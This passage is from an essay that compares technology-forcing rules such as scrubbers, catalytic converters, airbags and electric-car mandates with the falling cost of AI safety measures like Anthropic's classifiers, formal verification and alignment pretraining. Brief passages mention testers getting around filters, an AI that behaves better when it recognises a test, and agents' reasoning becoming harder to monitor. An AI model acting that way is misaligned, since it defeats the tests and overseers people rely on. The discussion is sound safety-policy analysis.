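Early cost estimates can be too high as well as too low. *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*, by Yeh, Rubin and colleagues, puts the learning rate for catalytic systems at 14% for construction and 42% for operation. The operating figure is probably too high, because part of the apparent fall in cost came from correcting early pessimism. Engineers in the early 1980s assumed that a catalyst would last about a year, because that was all manufacturers would guarantee, but by the late 1990s they expected eight years or more. Yeh and colleagues also found that the usual formula fits the early part of both curves badly. They suggest that American engineers, who had no experience with the technology, at first designed systems that were more cautious and expensive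 than necessary.

### Who paid for the learning

Catalytic systems provide better evidence than scrubbers that strict rules attract research, because countries introduced such rules at different times. Japan did so in the 1970s, and Japanese inventors' patents on these systems surged between 1974 and 1980. Germany followed in 1983 and 1984, and German patents rose from 1982 to 1992. Until the mid-1990s, cheap improvements to burners were enough to meet the looser American rules, and American inventors' patents showed no similar increase. Yeh and colleagues do not claim that this proves causation, but a worldwide change in technology or public opinion wouldn't explain why each country's surge came when it did.

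When the United States tightened its rules, American power stations could buy a mature technology, much of it under licence from Japanese and German firms. The US price of the catalyst fell from $830 per cubic foot in 1987 to $220 by 2000, although no American coal plant used it until 1993. As with solar panels, countries that bought late benefited from the learning investment of those that bought early. This helps the world overall, but it also gives each country a reason to wait for another to go first.

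### The catalytic converter

The 1970 law also covered cars. New models had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. The industry objected. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) describes a 1969 talk in which Chrysler's head of emission control told fellow engineers that carmakers had already done the job and that going further would cost the country $10 billion. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

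The limits were hard to meet together. A hotter engine burns its fuel more completely but produces more nitrogen oxides, so adjustments that reduced one pollutant tended to increase another. A catalytic converter avoids some of this conflict by treating the exhaust after it leaves the engine. The gases pass over platinum or a similar metal, which helps turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. A three-way converter also breaks up nitrogen oxides, but it works well only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. Keeping to that ratio requires an oxygen sensor and precise control of the fuel supply.

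Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process Characterizing the Development of the Three-Way*, reports that in 1957 the car industry's own researchers called catalysts the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust. California law would make exhaust controls compulsory once the state certified that practical devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they couldn't install any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. By August the carmakers had decided that they could equip the 1966 models with their own devices, mostly engine adjustments and air pumps. The suppliers therefore sold no converters, but because of their work the carmakers could no longer argue that nothing was available.

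Suppliers and carmakers disagreed again at federal hearings in 1972. The carmakers said no technology would be ready for mass production in time. Engelhard, a metals and chemicals company that was developing a converter with Ford, said its device had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles and it saw no reason why the device couldn't last the required 50,000. Ford replied that Engelhard had used lead-free fuel and a special oil that drivers wouldn't be able to buy in 1975. The objection was serious because lead ruins the catalyst. The converter became practical only after the government got the oil industry to supply unleaded petrol, so even a finished device can depend on changes that its maker doesn't control.

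The government delayed the limits several times. It set weaker ones for 1975, which most new cars met with a converter that treated carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. The full limit on hydrocarbons took effect in 1980 and the one on carbon monoxide in 1981. In 1977 Congress relaxed the future limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. Federal targets for nitrogen oxides didn't drop below 0.4 until an agreement with carmakers set a limit of 0.3 for 2001, 25 years after the original deadline.

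Yet one company, Volvo, had met all the original limits almost on time. In 1976 it obtained certification for a car with a three-way converter, and it began selling such cars in California late that year. In early 1975, a General Motors vice president had still called the three-way converter only a theoretical possibility. According to Dexter, high wages and a strong currency were hurting the Swedish companies Volvo and Saab in the American market, and both hoped better technology would protect their sales. He thinks that without foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown that mass production was practical, and the government might have weakened the standards. Still, the delay was partly necessary, because the Swedish cars had four-cylinder engines and nobody had yet adapted the system to the larger engines in most American drivers' cars.

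*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) tested whether the rules also increased invention. It used 2,098 US patents on car emission control from 1970 to 1998 and measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the required equipment. Higher costs went with more patents from both carmakers and suppliers in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when strict new limits were on the way. In most of the 1980s, when the limits didn't change, patents stayed below 50 a year.

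The timing fits, but the regression adds less evidence than it seems to. Lee and colleagues assumed that the cost of the equipment on each car stayed the same from 1970 to 1972 and again from 1984 until the new limits of 1994. Their measure of strictness therefore varied little within the two periods that matter. The result mainly confirms that patenting was high when strict rules were coming.

They also found that the early rules increased American firms' patenting even after they accounted for foreign firms' patents, and they take this as partial support for the Porter hypothesis. But more patents don't necessarily mean more profit, and the Swedish firms Volvo and Saab were the first to sell the three-way converter.

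The history of cars doesn't give a learning rate for the converter. The EPA estimated that the equipment needed for the 90% cuts cost about $746 per car, and that the tighter limits of 1994 added about $97. The total kept rising because the standards kept getting stricter, so it doesn't show whether meeting any one standard became cheaper. This history shows that a mandate can bring a neglected technology to market, but it provides much less evidence than the history of scrubbers about how fast the technology then gets cheaper.

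The rules also had an unplanned benefit. According to Johnson, engineers added sensors and electronic controls to manage emissions, and this led them to control the whole engine by computer, which made cars more reliable as well as cleaner. A forecast of the rules' costs and savings could hardly have included this gain in reliability.

### Airbags

In the same years, the government required the same companies to install *passive restraints*, which protect people in a crash even if they do nothing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ruled in 1970 that front seats must have them by July 1973 and all seats by July 1974. The standard limited the injuries that a test dummy could suffer in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles an hour, and officials made clear that they expected carmakers to use airbags.

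Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, compare the history of airbags with that of emission controls. General Motors tested airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets in 1973 and ordered 100,000 sets of sensors. From 1974 to 1976 it offered airbags as an option on some models, but gave up after selling only 10,000. Ford preferred a cheaper device, which NHTSA had agreed to accept, that stopped the car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it. NHTSA repeatedly delayed the airbag requirement and cancelled it in 1981, but the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983 and the government reinstated the rule in 1984. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988, and other companies soon followed.

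David Gerard and Lester Lave attributed the difference between the two cases to enforcement. The EPA could grant carmakers a one-year extension, but any longer delay needed an act of Congress. NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had much more to gain by resisting it. Lee and colleagues think this explanation gives too little weight to the technology. Gerard and Lave assumed that carmakers could have met both deadlines, but a complex system isn't necessarily ready for every car once a first version is on sale, especially when carmakers and suppliers have to develop it together.

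Both explanations are plausible, and two cases aren't enough to tell which matters more. General Motors was able to build and sell airbags by 1974, which supports Gerard and Lave. Converters also required carmakers and suppliers to work together, so the need for coordination can't be the whole difference. A better technical argument is that early airbags could injure people who were sitting in the wrong position. That was a good reason to take more time with airbags, since a faulty one can hurt the person it's meant to protect, while a faulty converter only lets out more pollution.

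Lee and colleagues counted 6,357 patents on car safety from 1968 to 1998, and airbag patents rose with the cost of required safety equipment, so inventors don't seem to have ignored the airbag rule. The delay seems to have come more from putting airbags into use than from inventing them.

In the 1970s, the protection airbags offered car buyers wasn't enough to create a market for them. This is surprising because converters mostly benefit people other than the buyer, so one might have expected airbags to need less help from the law. Some researchers credit the airbag's return in the late 1980s to customers who had become more willing to pay for safety. But the reinstated rule was taking effect at the same time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

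### California's electric cars

Scrubbers and catalytic converters are add-ons that leave the power station or engine in place. An electric car replaces the engine, so California's zero-emission vehicle mandate is the closest of these cases to a law that requires a new AI architecture. Lee and colleagues call such a change *competence-destroying* because it makes much of established firms' expertise less valuable, which gives those firms little reason to pursue it voluntarily.

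General Motors showed an electric prototype in January 1990. Later that year, the California Air Resources Board required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of each large carmaker's sales in the state by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. The batteries of the time were heavy and expensive, and gave cars only a short range. In 1996, after expert advisers had concluded that better batteries wouldn't be ready, the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002. It kept the 10% target for 2003 but later let carmakers meet most of it with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors leased about 1,000 of its EV1 electric cars to drivers, then took them back and destroyed most.

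Electric cars and plug-in hybrids together didn't reach 10% of new car sales in California until about 2021, eighteen years after the original deadline. By 2024 their share was about a quarter. The crucial change was the fall in the price of lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers first mass-produced for phones, cameras and laptops and later for the Chinese car market. The mandate was probably not the main reason California eventually reached the goal.

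The mandate also gave makers of electric cars a direct source of income, because a company that sold more than its quota could sell credits to one that sold fewer. Tesla earned more than $100 million from these credits in 2013, when it was still a small company. Lee and colleagues also credit the mandate with encouraging hybrids. It probably did to some extent, but Toyota began selling the Prius in Japan in 1997, before California required anything of the kind.

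California couldn't force the development of better batteries, because its market was too small to transform the battery industry by itself and carmakers didn't know how to make them. The better batteries came from another industry, and the mandate then helped companies use them. If a safe AI architecture lacked one essential capability, a mandate might similarly have little effect until someone had developed that capability for another purpose.

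### Do regulators overestimate the cost?

People who favour strict rules often point out that earlier ones cost less than expected. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, is the best-known test of this claim. It compared forecasts for 28 rules, most of them American, with later estimates of their actual costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

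A forecast of a rule's total cost can be too high even if compliance gets no cheaper. Suppose a regulator expects a rule to remove 100 tons of pollution at $10 a ton, for a total of $1,000. If the rule removes only 70 tons, the total is $700, but the cost per ton hasn't changed. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson found that this kind of error was common, because some firms didn't comply or there was less pollution to remove than the regulator had thought. Forecasts of the cost per unit by the EPA and the American workplace safety agency were often accurate, and those that were wrong were too high about as often as too low.

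Rules that used economic incentives, such as taxes or tradable permits, were an exception. Their unit costs were consistently lower than forecast, partly because of innovations that regulators hadn't anticipated. Such rules also let firms choose among more ways to comply, as power companies did when they switched to low-sulphur coal after 1990, and a regulator can easily miss the cheapest one.

These results suggest that a dramatic fall in cost is possible but can't be counted on. If mandates routinely made compliance much cheaper than expected, regulators' estimates of unit costs would nearly always be too high, and they aren't. But the estimates may look more accurate than they are, because many follow-up studies cover only the first few years of a rule and can miss slower declines. Scrubbers, for example, took about two decades to halve in cost.

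### When forcing works

Four conditions recur in these cases: a target that regulators can measure, a deadline that companies take seriously, a technology that already works at least as a prototype, and suppliers who profit if the rule takes effect.

| Rule | Target | Deadline | Technology at the start | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers, 1970s | Sulphur dioxide emitted or removed | Upheld in court | In use in Japan | Sixteen firms by the end of the decade |
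| Catalytic converter, 1970 | Grams per mile | Five or six years late, with a weaker limit on nitrogen oxides | Prototypes | Chemical and metals companies |
| Airbags, 1970 | Injuries to a test dummy | Delayed, cancelled and reinstated | Prototypes | Makers of parts such as sensors |
| Electric cars, 1990 | Share of sales | Mostly withdrawn | Cars with inadequate batteries | Few with a suitable battery |

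All of these rules had a measurable target, including those that went badly, so a measurable target isn't enough, though it may be necessary. Companies can also cheat on the tests. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to control nitrogen oxides fully only under test conditions. A regulator who relied on tests of an AI system would have a similar problem if the system behaved better when it recognised a test.

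The emissions mandate worked even though its deadlines slipped. Carmakers repeatedly won delays, but they had to meet weaker limits in the meantime, and these were strict enough to put catalytic converters on most new cars in 1975. The airbag rule had no interim requirement, so each postponement left carmakers with almost nothing to do. An early, partial requirement seems to work better than an ambitious deadline that the government later abandons.

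Suppliers matter because they can contradict regulated companies, which have an interest in saying that a target is impossible and usually know more about the technology than the regulator does. Engelhard stood to make money if Congress kept the limits, so it had good reason to contradict Ford in public. If only the regulated companies can build the safer product, as may be the case with frontier AI, nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to contradict them.

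The four conditions come mostly from looking back at famous successes, so it's easy to make too much of them. Rubin and colleagues could estimate learning rates for scrubbers and catalytic systems only because thousands of engineers had spent decades installing and improving them. There are no similar estimates for coal cleaning or the other approaches that inventors abandoned. Rubin and colleagues suggested that their rates might also apply to carbon capture equipment, which uses similar chemistry, but governments have rarely required power stations to install it, and few stations have.

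Even the 28 rules that Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson studied aren't a random sample, because they needed rules whose costs someone had later checked. A fair test would list every standard that went beyond existing technology when the government set it, including those it later dropped, and count how many led to an affordable product. Without such a list, nobody can say whether scrubbers are a typical result of technology forcing or one of its best.

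## What has happened to the cost of AI safety measures

No AI safety measure has a cost record as long as those of scrubbers or solar panels. But developers have published costs for a few add-on safeguards, and some have quickly become much cheaper. The best-documented case is a filter that Anthropic built to stop people from using its Claude models to develop weapons.

### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers. Each is a language model that detects harmful text, and the "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not discuss. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a model write many permitted and forbidden conversations based on these rules, then trained the filters on them. One filter checked the user's request, and another checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it and could stop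 it partway.

An early prototype of the filters resisted more than 3,000 hours of paid testers' attempts to get around it well, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then added more rules about harmless topics, reset the thresholds for refusing and built the filters from a smaller model. The improved version blocked 95% of a large set of automated attempts to get around Claude's safety training, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It raised the computing cost by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

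The next version came out in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds about 1% to the computing cost and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. These figures suggest that the added computing cost and the refusals of harmless queries both fell by more than four-fifths in a year, but the two versions were measured against different baselines.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
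|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7%, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 1%, on Claude Opus 4 |
| Refusals | 0.38 points more than without filters, in 5,000 conversations | 0.05%, in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| Subject of the rules | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The fall in computing cost seems to be real. Opus 4 takes more compute to run than a Sonnet model, so the same filter adds a smaller percentage, which makes the new version look better. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) also compares the filters directly, and the new one uses 3.5% as much compute as the older one. Applying that ratio to the original 23.7% overhead gives about 0.8%, close to the figure Anthropic reports.

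Most of the apparent fall in refusals, however, comes from the change of baseline. The first version's increase of 0.38 percentage points was only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced that version, says the increase wasn't statistically significant. The 2025 filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when their rules also covered the other kinds of weapon. Cunningham and colleagues measured both designs on real traffic and found refusal rates of 0.073% for the older and 0.050% for the newer, a drop of about a third, compared with the 87% given in Anthropic's announcement.

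### Where the savings came from

Cunningham and colleagues built the new filter in three steps and measured each one.

| Design | Computing cost | Refusals | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| A cheap screen, then a full check if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
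| A screen that reuses Claude's own computation | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The first step made the filter 50% more expensive. Testers had found ways around the older design, which checked requests and answers separately. A single filter that checked them together was harder to get around, but it used a larger model to check the answers.

The second step saved money by using a small model to screen every conversation and pass only about 10% to a better model. The small model could err on the side of caution because a flag led to a second check, not straight to a refusal. If a full check costs 1 and the screen costs a third of that, the average cost per conversation is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. This is an example of Ozzie Gooen's concentrated safety tax, where the expensive safeguard applies only when someone has reason to expect danger.

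In the third step, the researchers replaced the small model with a *linear probe*. As Claude reads and writes, it calculates a huge number of intermediate values, called activations, which it normally discards. The probe turns them into an estimate of how likely the conversation is to be harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In one example from the paper, the probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Almost all the computation then comes from the full check, which runs only on the 5.5% of conversations that the probe passes on. The average falls from 0.43 to 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

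The full check also got better, because it combines the probe's score with a separate filter's, and the two tend to make different mistakes. The final design had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on one weakness found in about 198,000 queries. At the oldest design's rate, testers would have found about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The gain in protection is therefore less certain than the saving in cost.

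The cost fell by a factor of about 43 between the most expensive version and the cheapest, but not all of that saving came from better design. Building the full check on a newer model and running it more efficiently cut the cost by a factor of 3, and some of that is general progress in AI. In proportional terms, as in an experience curve, this factor of 3 accounts for a little under a third of the decline, while the probe accounts for more than half.

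### Why Anthropic did the work

No law required these filters. Sharma and colleagues developed them under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that allowed the company to release more capable models only if it reduced their risks to an acceptable level. Filters that people could easily get around wouldn't have been enough, so Anthropic had in effect set itself a technology-forcing standard. Once it had filters, it also had a commercial reason to improve them. A filter that adds 23.7% to the cost of every conversation is a large expense for a company with millions of users, and Cunningham and colleagues say the cost and the refusals had limited where Anthropic could use it.

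This fits the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, in which a requirement leads to research on cheaper ways to meet it. The evidence is thin, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without its policy. OpenAI also uses a fast first filter to decide which conversations need a more expensive check, so the idea may have been obvious to any company paying to check everything. The probe also builds on interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models, which Anthropic had been doing partly for other reasons. A company can relax its own standard more easily than it can change a law, so a voluntary policy gives outside suppliers and researchers less reason to count on future demand.

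The cost fell by a factor of about 29, from 100 to 3.5, between the two published versions. Two points can't show whether the cost follows an experience curve, because some curve fits any two points perfectly. The fitted learning rate would be 49% if the total number of conversations checked had doubled five times between the versions, and 28% if it had doubled ten times. Two points also give no measure of scatter, which Lafond and colleagues need to estimate how wrong a forecast might be. The intermediate designs don't help, because they were stages of one research project, and their cost rose before it fell.

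### Proofs about software

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Testing shows only that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried. Verification matters for AI safety because AI systems can now find and exploit flaws in ordinary software, and people increasingly rely on AI-written code.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification, used to be extremely expensive. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and memory. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and specialists spent 20 person-years verifying it. By contrast, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a joint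 project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases it had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof.

The new proofs cover far less per program. The proof for seL4 shows that the kernel's code does what its specification says in every case. A typical new proof shows that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, when run in a single thread on a particular type of chip. A library with such a proof could still give wrong answers, or fail when another program uses it differently. Dividing 20 person-years by the effort needed for one new proof would therefore greatly exaggerate the progress.

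The length of the proofs isn't a good measure either. The total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) works out at about 1.5 million lines per library, several times the length of the seL4 proof, but Claude's proofs establish less.

Even so, the fall in cost must be large, because hardly anyone would have paid specialists to write 123 proofs of even this limited kind. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that AI would be good at writing proofs because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid one. Nonsense from an AI system therefore does little harm, since the system can try again. Most safety work has no such checker. For example, a developer can't automatically get a reliable answer, thousands of times a day, about whether a model is honest. Verification may therefore have become cheaper much faster than other safety measures will.

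The fall in the cost of proofs did not depend on mandates or subsidies for verification. It was a side effect of companies building language models that were good at programming and mathematics, which they did because those skills are valuable. As with cheaper chips, such progress lowers the safety tax only if it helps the safe option more than its rival, and AI has also made unverified code cheaper to write. If code becomes ten times cheaper and proofs a hundred times cheaper, the extra cost of verification falls by nine-tenths relative to the cost of the code.

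A proof also requires work that AI has not made as cheap. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification, the statement of what the program should do. As proofs get cheaper, writing the right specification becomes most of the difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their point is sound. If, for example, specification makes up 20% of the original cost and doesn't get cheaper, while the rest becomes 100 times cheaper, the total falls to 20.8% of the original, less than a fivefold saving.

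Specification is an even bigger problem for AI models, because harmful advice, unlike a memory error, has no exact definition. Cheaper verification can make the software around a model more secure without showing that the model itself is safe.

### Safety through training data

A third measure seems to have been fairly cheap from the beginning. *Alignment Pretraining* trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and added synthetic stories and articles about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations. These made up about 1% of the training text. Each model then faced thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was tempting but unsafe. The model trained with the synthetic text chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained without it. On scenarios that none of the synthetic text had covered,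 the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

The difference remained after both models had the further training that developers normally give a model before releasing it. With instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the unsafe action 34% of the time, and the other model 9%.

The main drawback was lost capability. The average score on seven tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the researchers added the text throughout training, and to 0.47 when they added it only near the end. Adding it late reduced unsafe choices almost as much, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. It also works on a model that already exists, which avoids another full training run. Each full run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip.

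The drop from 0.49 to 0.45 is about 8% of the score, so the researchers are a little generous in calling it a minimal safety tax. On a test of general knowledge, the late versions scored 0.47 against 0.53 for the ordinary model, although the late method did better on average. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers couldn't afford to train each model several times. A larger uncertainty is whether a model that picks the safe answer in a two-choice test will also act safely over a long task, which these models were too weak to attempt.

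This study gives no trend over time, but it shows how much the cost of a safety measure can depend on when in training a developer applies it. Researchers reduced the cost by trying a few variations, as with Xie and colleagues' rephrased safety examples. Some safety measures therefore probably look costly only because nobody has tried the less costly versions.

### Safeguards that become harder to maintain

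Better AI can also make a safeguard less effective, so developers have to spend more to keep the same protection. One cheap safeguard for AI agents is to have a second model read the reasoning that many agents write down before they act, and raise an alarm if an agent seems to be planning something harmful. The agent writes this reasoning anyway, so the main extra cost is reading it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than the team had expected.

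If this continues, the price of reading an agent's reasoning could keep falling while the cost of adequate oversight rises. A developer who can no longer learn enough from the reasoning could have a second system redo the work and compare the results, which at worst doubles the computing cost. Another option is to develop new methods of looking inside the model, which adds a research cost. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, θ would be high, meaning that safety gets much harder as performance improves.

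Anthropic's filters show both effects. Testers found weaknesses in the older design, and fixing them initially increased the computation needed by half. The researchers then found savings that far outweighed the increase, but such savings aren't guaranteed. A probe also reads the activations of one model, so developers have to train a new probe for each new model. Training a probe takes little effort, but testing whether it still works takes more, and Cunningham and colleagues think that regular testing by people remains essential.

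An experience curve for a safety measure has to track the cost of a fixed level of protection. Rubin and colleagues did this for scrubbers by measuring the cost of removing 90% of the sulphur from a standard plant's exhaust. Protection is harder to hold fixed for an AI filter, because people learn new ways around it and the models it protects change every few months. A filter that costs the same and scores the same on last year's tests may give less protection than it did a year ago.

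### What counts as output when copies are free

Because nobody learns anything from copying a finished filter, the experience that matters for software has to come from use.

Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, offer a way to think about this. They mainly had robots in mind, but their model applies to any technology that improves with data from its own use. Two firms each put K₁ units to work in the first period and have K₂ in the second. Each firm's profit is

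r·K₁·η₀ − (c₁/2)·K₁² + δ·[r·K₂·η(N) − (c₂/2)·(K₂ − K₁)²].

Here r is the revenue per unit of output, η₀ is the technology's initial productivity, and η(N) is its productivity after the firm has learned from N units' worth of data. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the cost of adding units, and δ is the weight the firm gives to future profit. N is the firm's own K₁ if each firm keeps its data to itself, and the sum of both firms' K₁ if they pool their data.

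In the simplest version, where the price of output is fixed, pooling leaves the two firms better off overall. But they deploy too little in the first period, because neither counts the benefit of its data to the other. Pooling can make firms deploy less than they would separately. If the technology soon stops improving with more data, a firm that gets its rival's data has little reason to collect its own. For this reason, Tong and Manea warn that a uniform subsidy for early adopters may be poorly targeted.

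Companies could gain a lot from pooling data where more data keeps improving a safety measure. Suppose a filter's error rate falls by 20% each time the amount of data doubles, and ten companies each have the same amount. Pooling would give each company ten times as much data, or about 3.3 doublings, and cut the error rate by about 52%.

Competition can stop firms from sharing data. When pooled data makes two competing firms more productive, they sell more and the price falls, so a firm may earn less by sharing its data than by keeping it. A firm loses little by sharing safety data if the resulting safeguards only prevent accidents that would damage the whole industry's reputation, but it could lose a lot if they let a rival release a more capable model sooner.

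Anthropic learned less from using its filters than the model might imply. Sharma and colleagues trained their filters mainly on synthetic conversations and took extra harmless examples from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. More training data improved the 2025 filters considerably, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe stopped improving once it had about a quarter of the available data. Real traffic was useful mostly for measuring how often the filters refused harmless requests.

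Developers seem to have learned most from failures. Paid testers sent about 695,000 queries to the older design and found 13 serious weaknesses, and problems of this kind led to the redesign. Ordinary use produces far fewer informative cases. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a filter that checks a million conversations refuses 500, and the other conversations mostly confirm what the developer already knew. The best measure of "cumulative output" for a filter might be the number of distinct failures its developers have studied. A good testing programme could increase that number quickly even if few customers used the product.

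This is good news for a safe design with few users, since its developers could pay testers to provide some of the necessary experience. It also means that a law requiring every company to run a filter might do little to lower the filter's cost through practice alone. The law would help more if it gave companies a reason to pay for research or required them to report failures so that others could learn from them.

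### Cheaper filters and safe architectures

Anthropic's filters show that the first published cost of a safety measure can be a poor guide to its later cost. The company cut the filters' added computing cost by more than nine-tenths in about a year, without relying on a subsidy or cheaper chips. Ruling out such filters in 2025 because of the 23.7% added computing cost would have been a mistake. The same caution applies to early cost estimates for safe architectures.

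But the savings came largely from features of existing AI systems. The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations Claude has already done. Alignment pretraining adds little expense because developers already train on vast amounts of text and can easily add a little more. A safe architecture might borrow some of these methods, especially if it is also a neural network. For example, an inexpensive screen could reduce the cost of using Scientist AI as a guardrail by sending it only the suspicious actions. But these methods don't cover the cost of developing the new architecture, and they can't make up for the years of work that have gone into its rivals.

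Cheaper add-ons can also make a safe architecture less competitive. Suppose an agent costs $1.00 per task and a safe architecture can do the same task for $1.20. When a filter added 23.7%, the agent with the filter cost about $1.24, so the safe architecture was cheaper. With a filter that adds 1%, the agent costs $1.01, and the safe architecture is 19% more expensive.

Comparing the cost of a guarded agent with that of a non-agentic design is fair only if both offer the same protection, and they may not. Anthropic's filter screens conversations for a few kinds of weapon. It isn't designed to detect an agent pursuing a harmful goal of its own, which is the main danger that non-agentic designs are meant to avoid. A customer or regulator who sees only that the guarded agent passes its tests at a cost of 1% could easily treat the two as equivalent.

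The filters became cheaper per use, verification needed less expert labour, and the training data method kept most of a model's existing abilities. But the part of the safety tax that matters most for a non-agentic design is the loss of the abilities it leaves out, and none of the three measures restored such abilities. They therefore don't help a system that only makes predictions to do the work of an agent.

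## Are non-agentic designs behind because they are neglected?

A system that only makes predictions may lack an agent's abilities because prediction can't supply them, or because hardly anyone has tried to build a better one. The second explanation leads to what can be called the *neglect argument*:

1. An AI design gets better with research and use.
2. Research and use go to designs that people expect to be competitive.
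3. Non-agentic designs have had little of either.
4. With comparable effort, the gap between them and agents would become small enough to tolerate.

If all of this is true, non-agentic designs are behind partly because people expect them to be. When investors reject a design as too weak, its developers have less money to improve it.

Neglect can explain part of a gap without being the reason a design is uncompetitive. Suppose the gap in performance shrinks with research in the same way as the costs in Ouassou and colleagues' formula:

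g(y) = f + (g₀ − f) · (y/y₀)^(−d).

Here g₀ is today's gap, y₀ is total research spending so far, y is total spending by a later date, d is how strongly spending narrows the gap, and f is the part of the gap that no research can remove. Suppose today's gap is 60%, customers would tolerate 10%, and d is 0.5, so quadrupling total spending halves the removable part. If f is 5%, total spending has to grow 121-fold before customers accept the design. If f is 20%, no amount of spending is enough, even though neglect accounts for two-thirds of today's gap. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured f for any non-agentic design.

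### Do expectations decide what gets funded?

Most technologies improve with research and use, though some, such as nuclear power, haven't become cheaper. Research has improved language models unusually quickly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports that better algorithms have doubled the effective computing power behind these models about every eight months, and that the pace seems to depend on how much companies invest. At that rate, a design would fall behind by a factor of eight in two years if it got none of these improvements, but would keep up if it could borrow them all.

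In Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, Shah and colleagues assume that the current way of building AI will remain dominant. They give three main reasons: the current approach has a strong record, they see no insurmountable barrier to further progress before 2030, and they know of no alternative that comes close.

Shah and colleagues also think the standard approach's lead discourages investment in alternatives. Companies have bought chips and built data centres for it, and a large workforce has trained in it. The online education company Coursera counted 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023. Research on an unproven alternative is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and a switch could make existing equipment and skills less valuable. Rising training costs strengthen the case for alternatives, because the more expensive the standard approach gets,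 the more a cheaper one is worth. The cost of training a leading model grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or about a thousandfold in total. Shah and colleagues still expect the vast majority of research money to stay with the standard approach.

Their plan is an example of expectations steering research. Because they find it plausible that very capable AI will arrive by 2030, they focus on safety measures that developers can quickly add to existing training, and leave more fundamental research out of the plan. This is sensible for one company, but if every company did the same, almost all safety research would go to designs that already dominate.

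The argument fits Scientist AI less well than it first seems to. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as the use of learning and search, with large amounts of computing power and data and better algorithms. Their examples of alternatives are digital copies of human minds and systems that hardly learn. Scientist AI would be a large neural network trained on a lot of text, so it falls within this paradigm. It could run on chips that companies already own, and most of their engineers' skills would still be useful.

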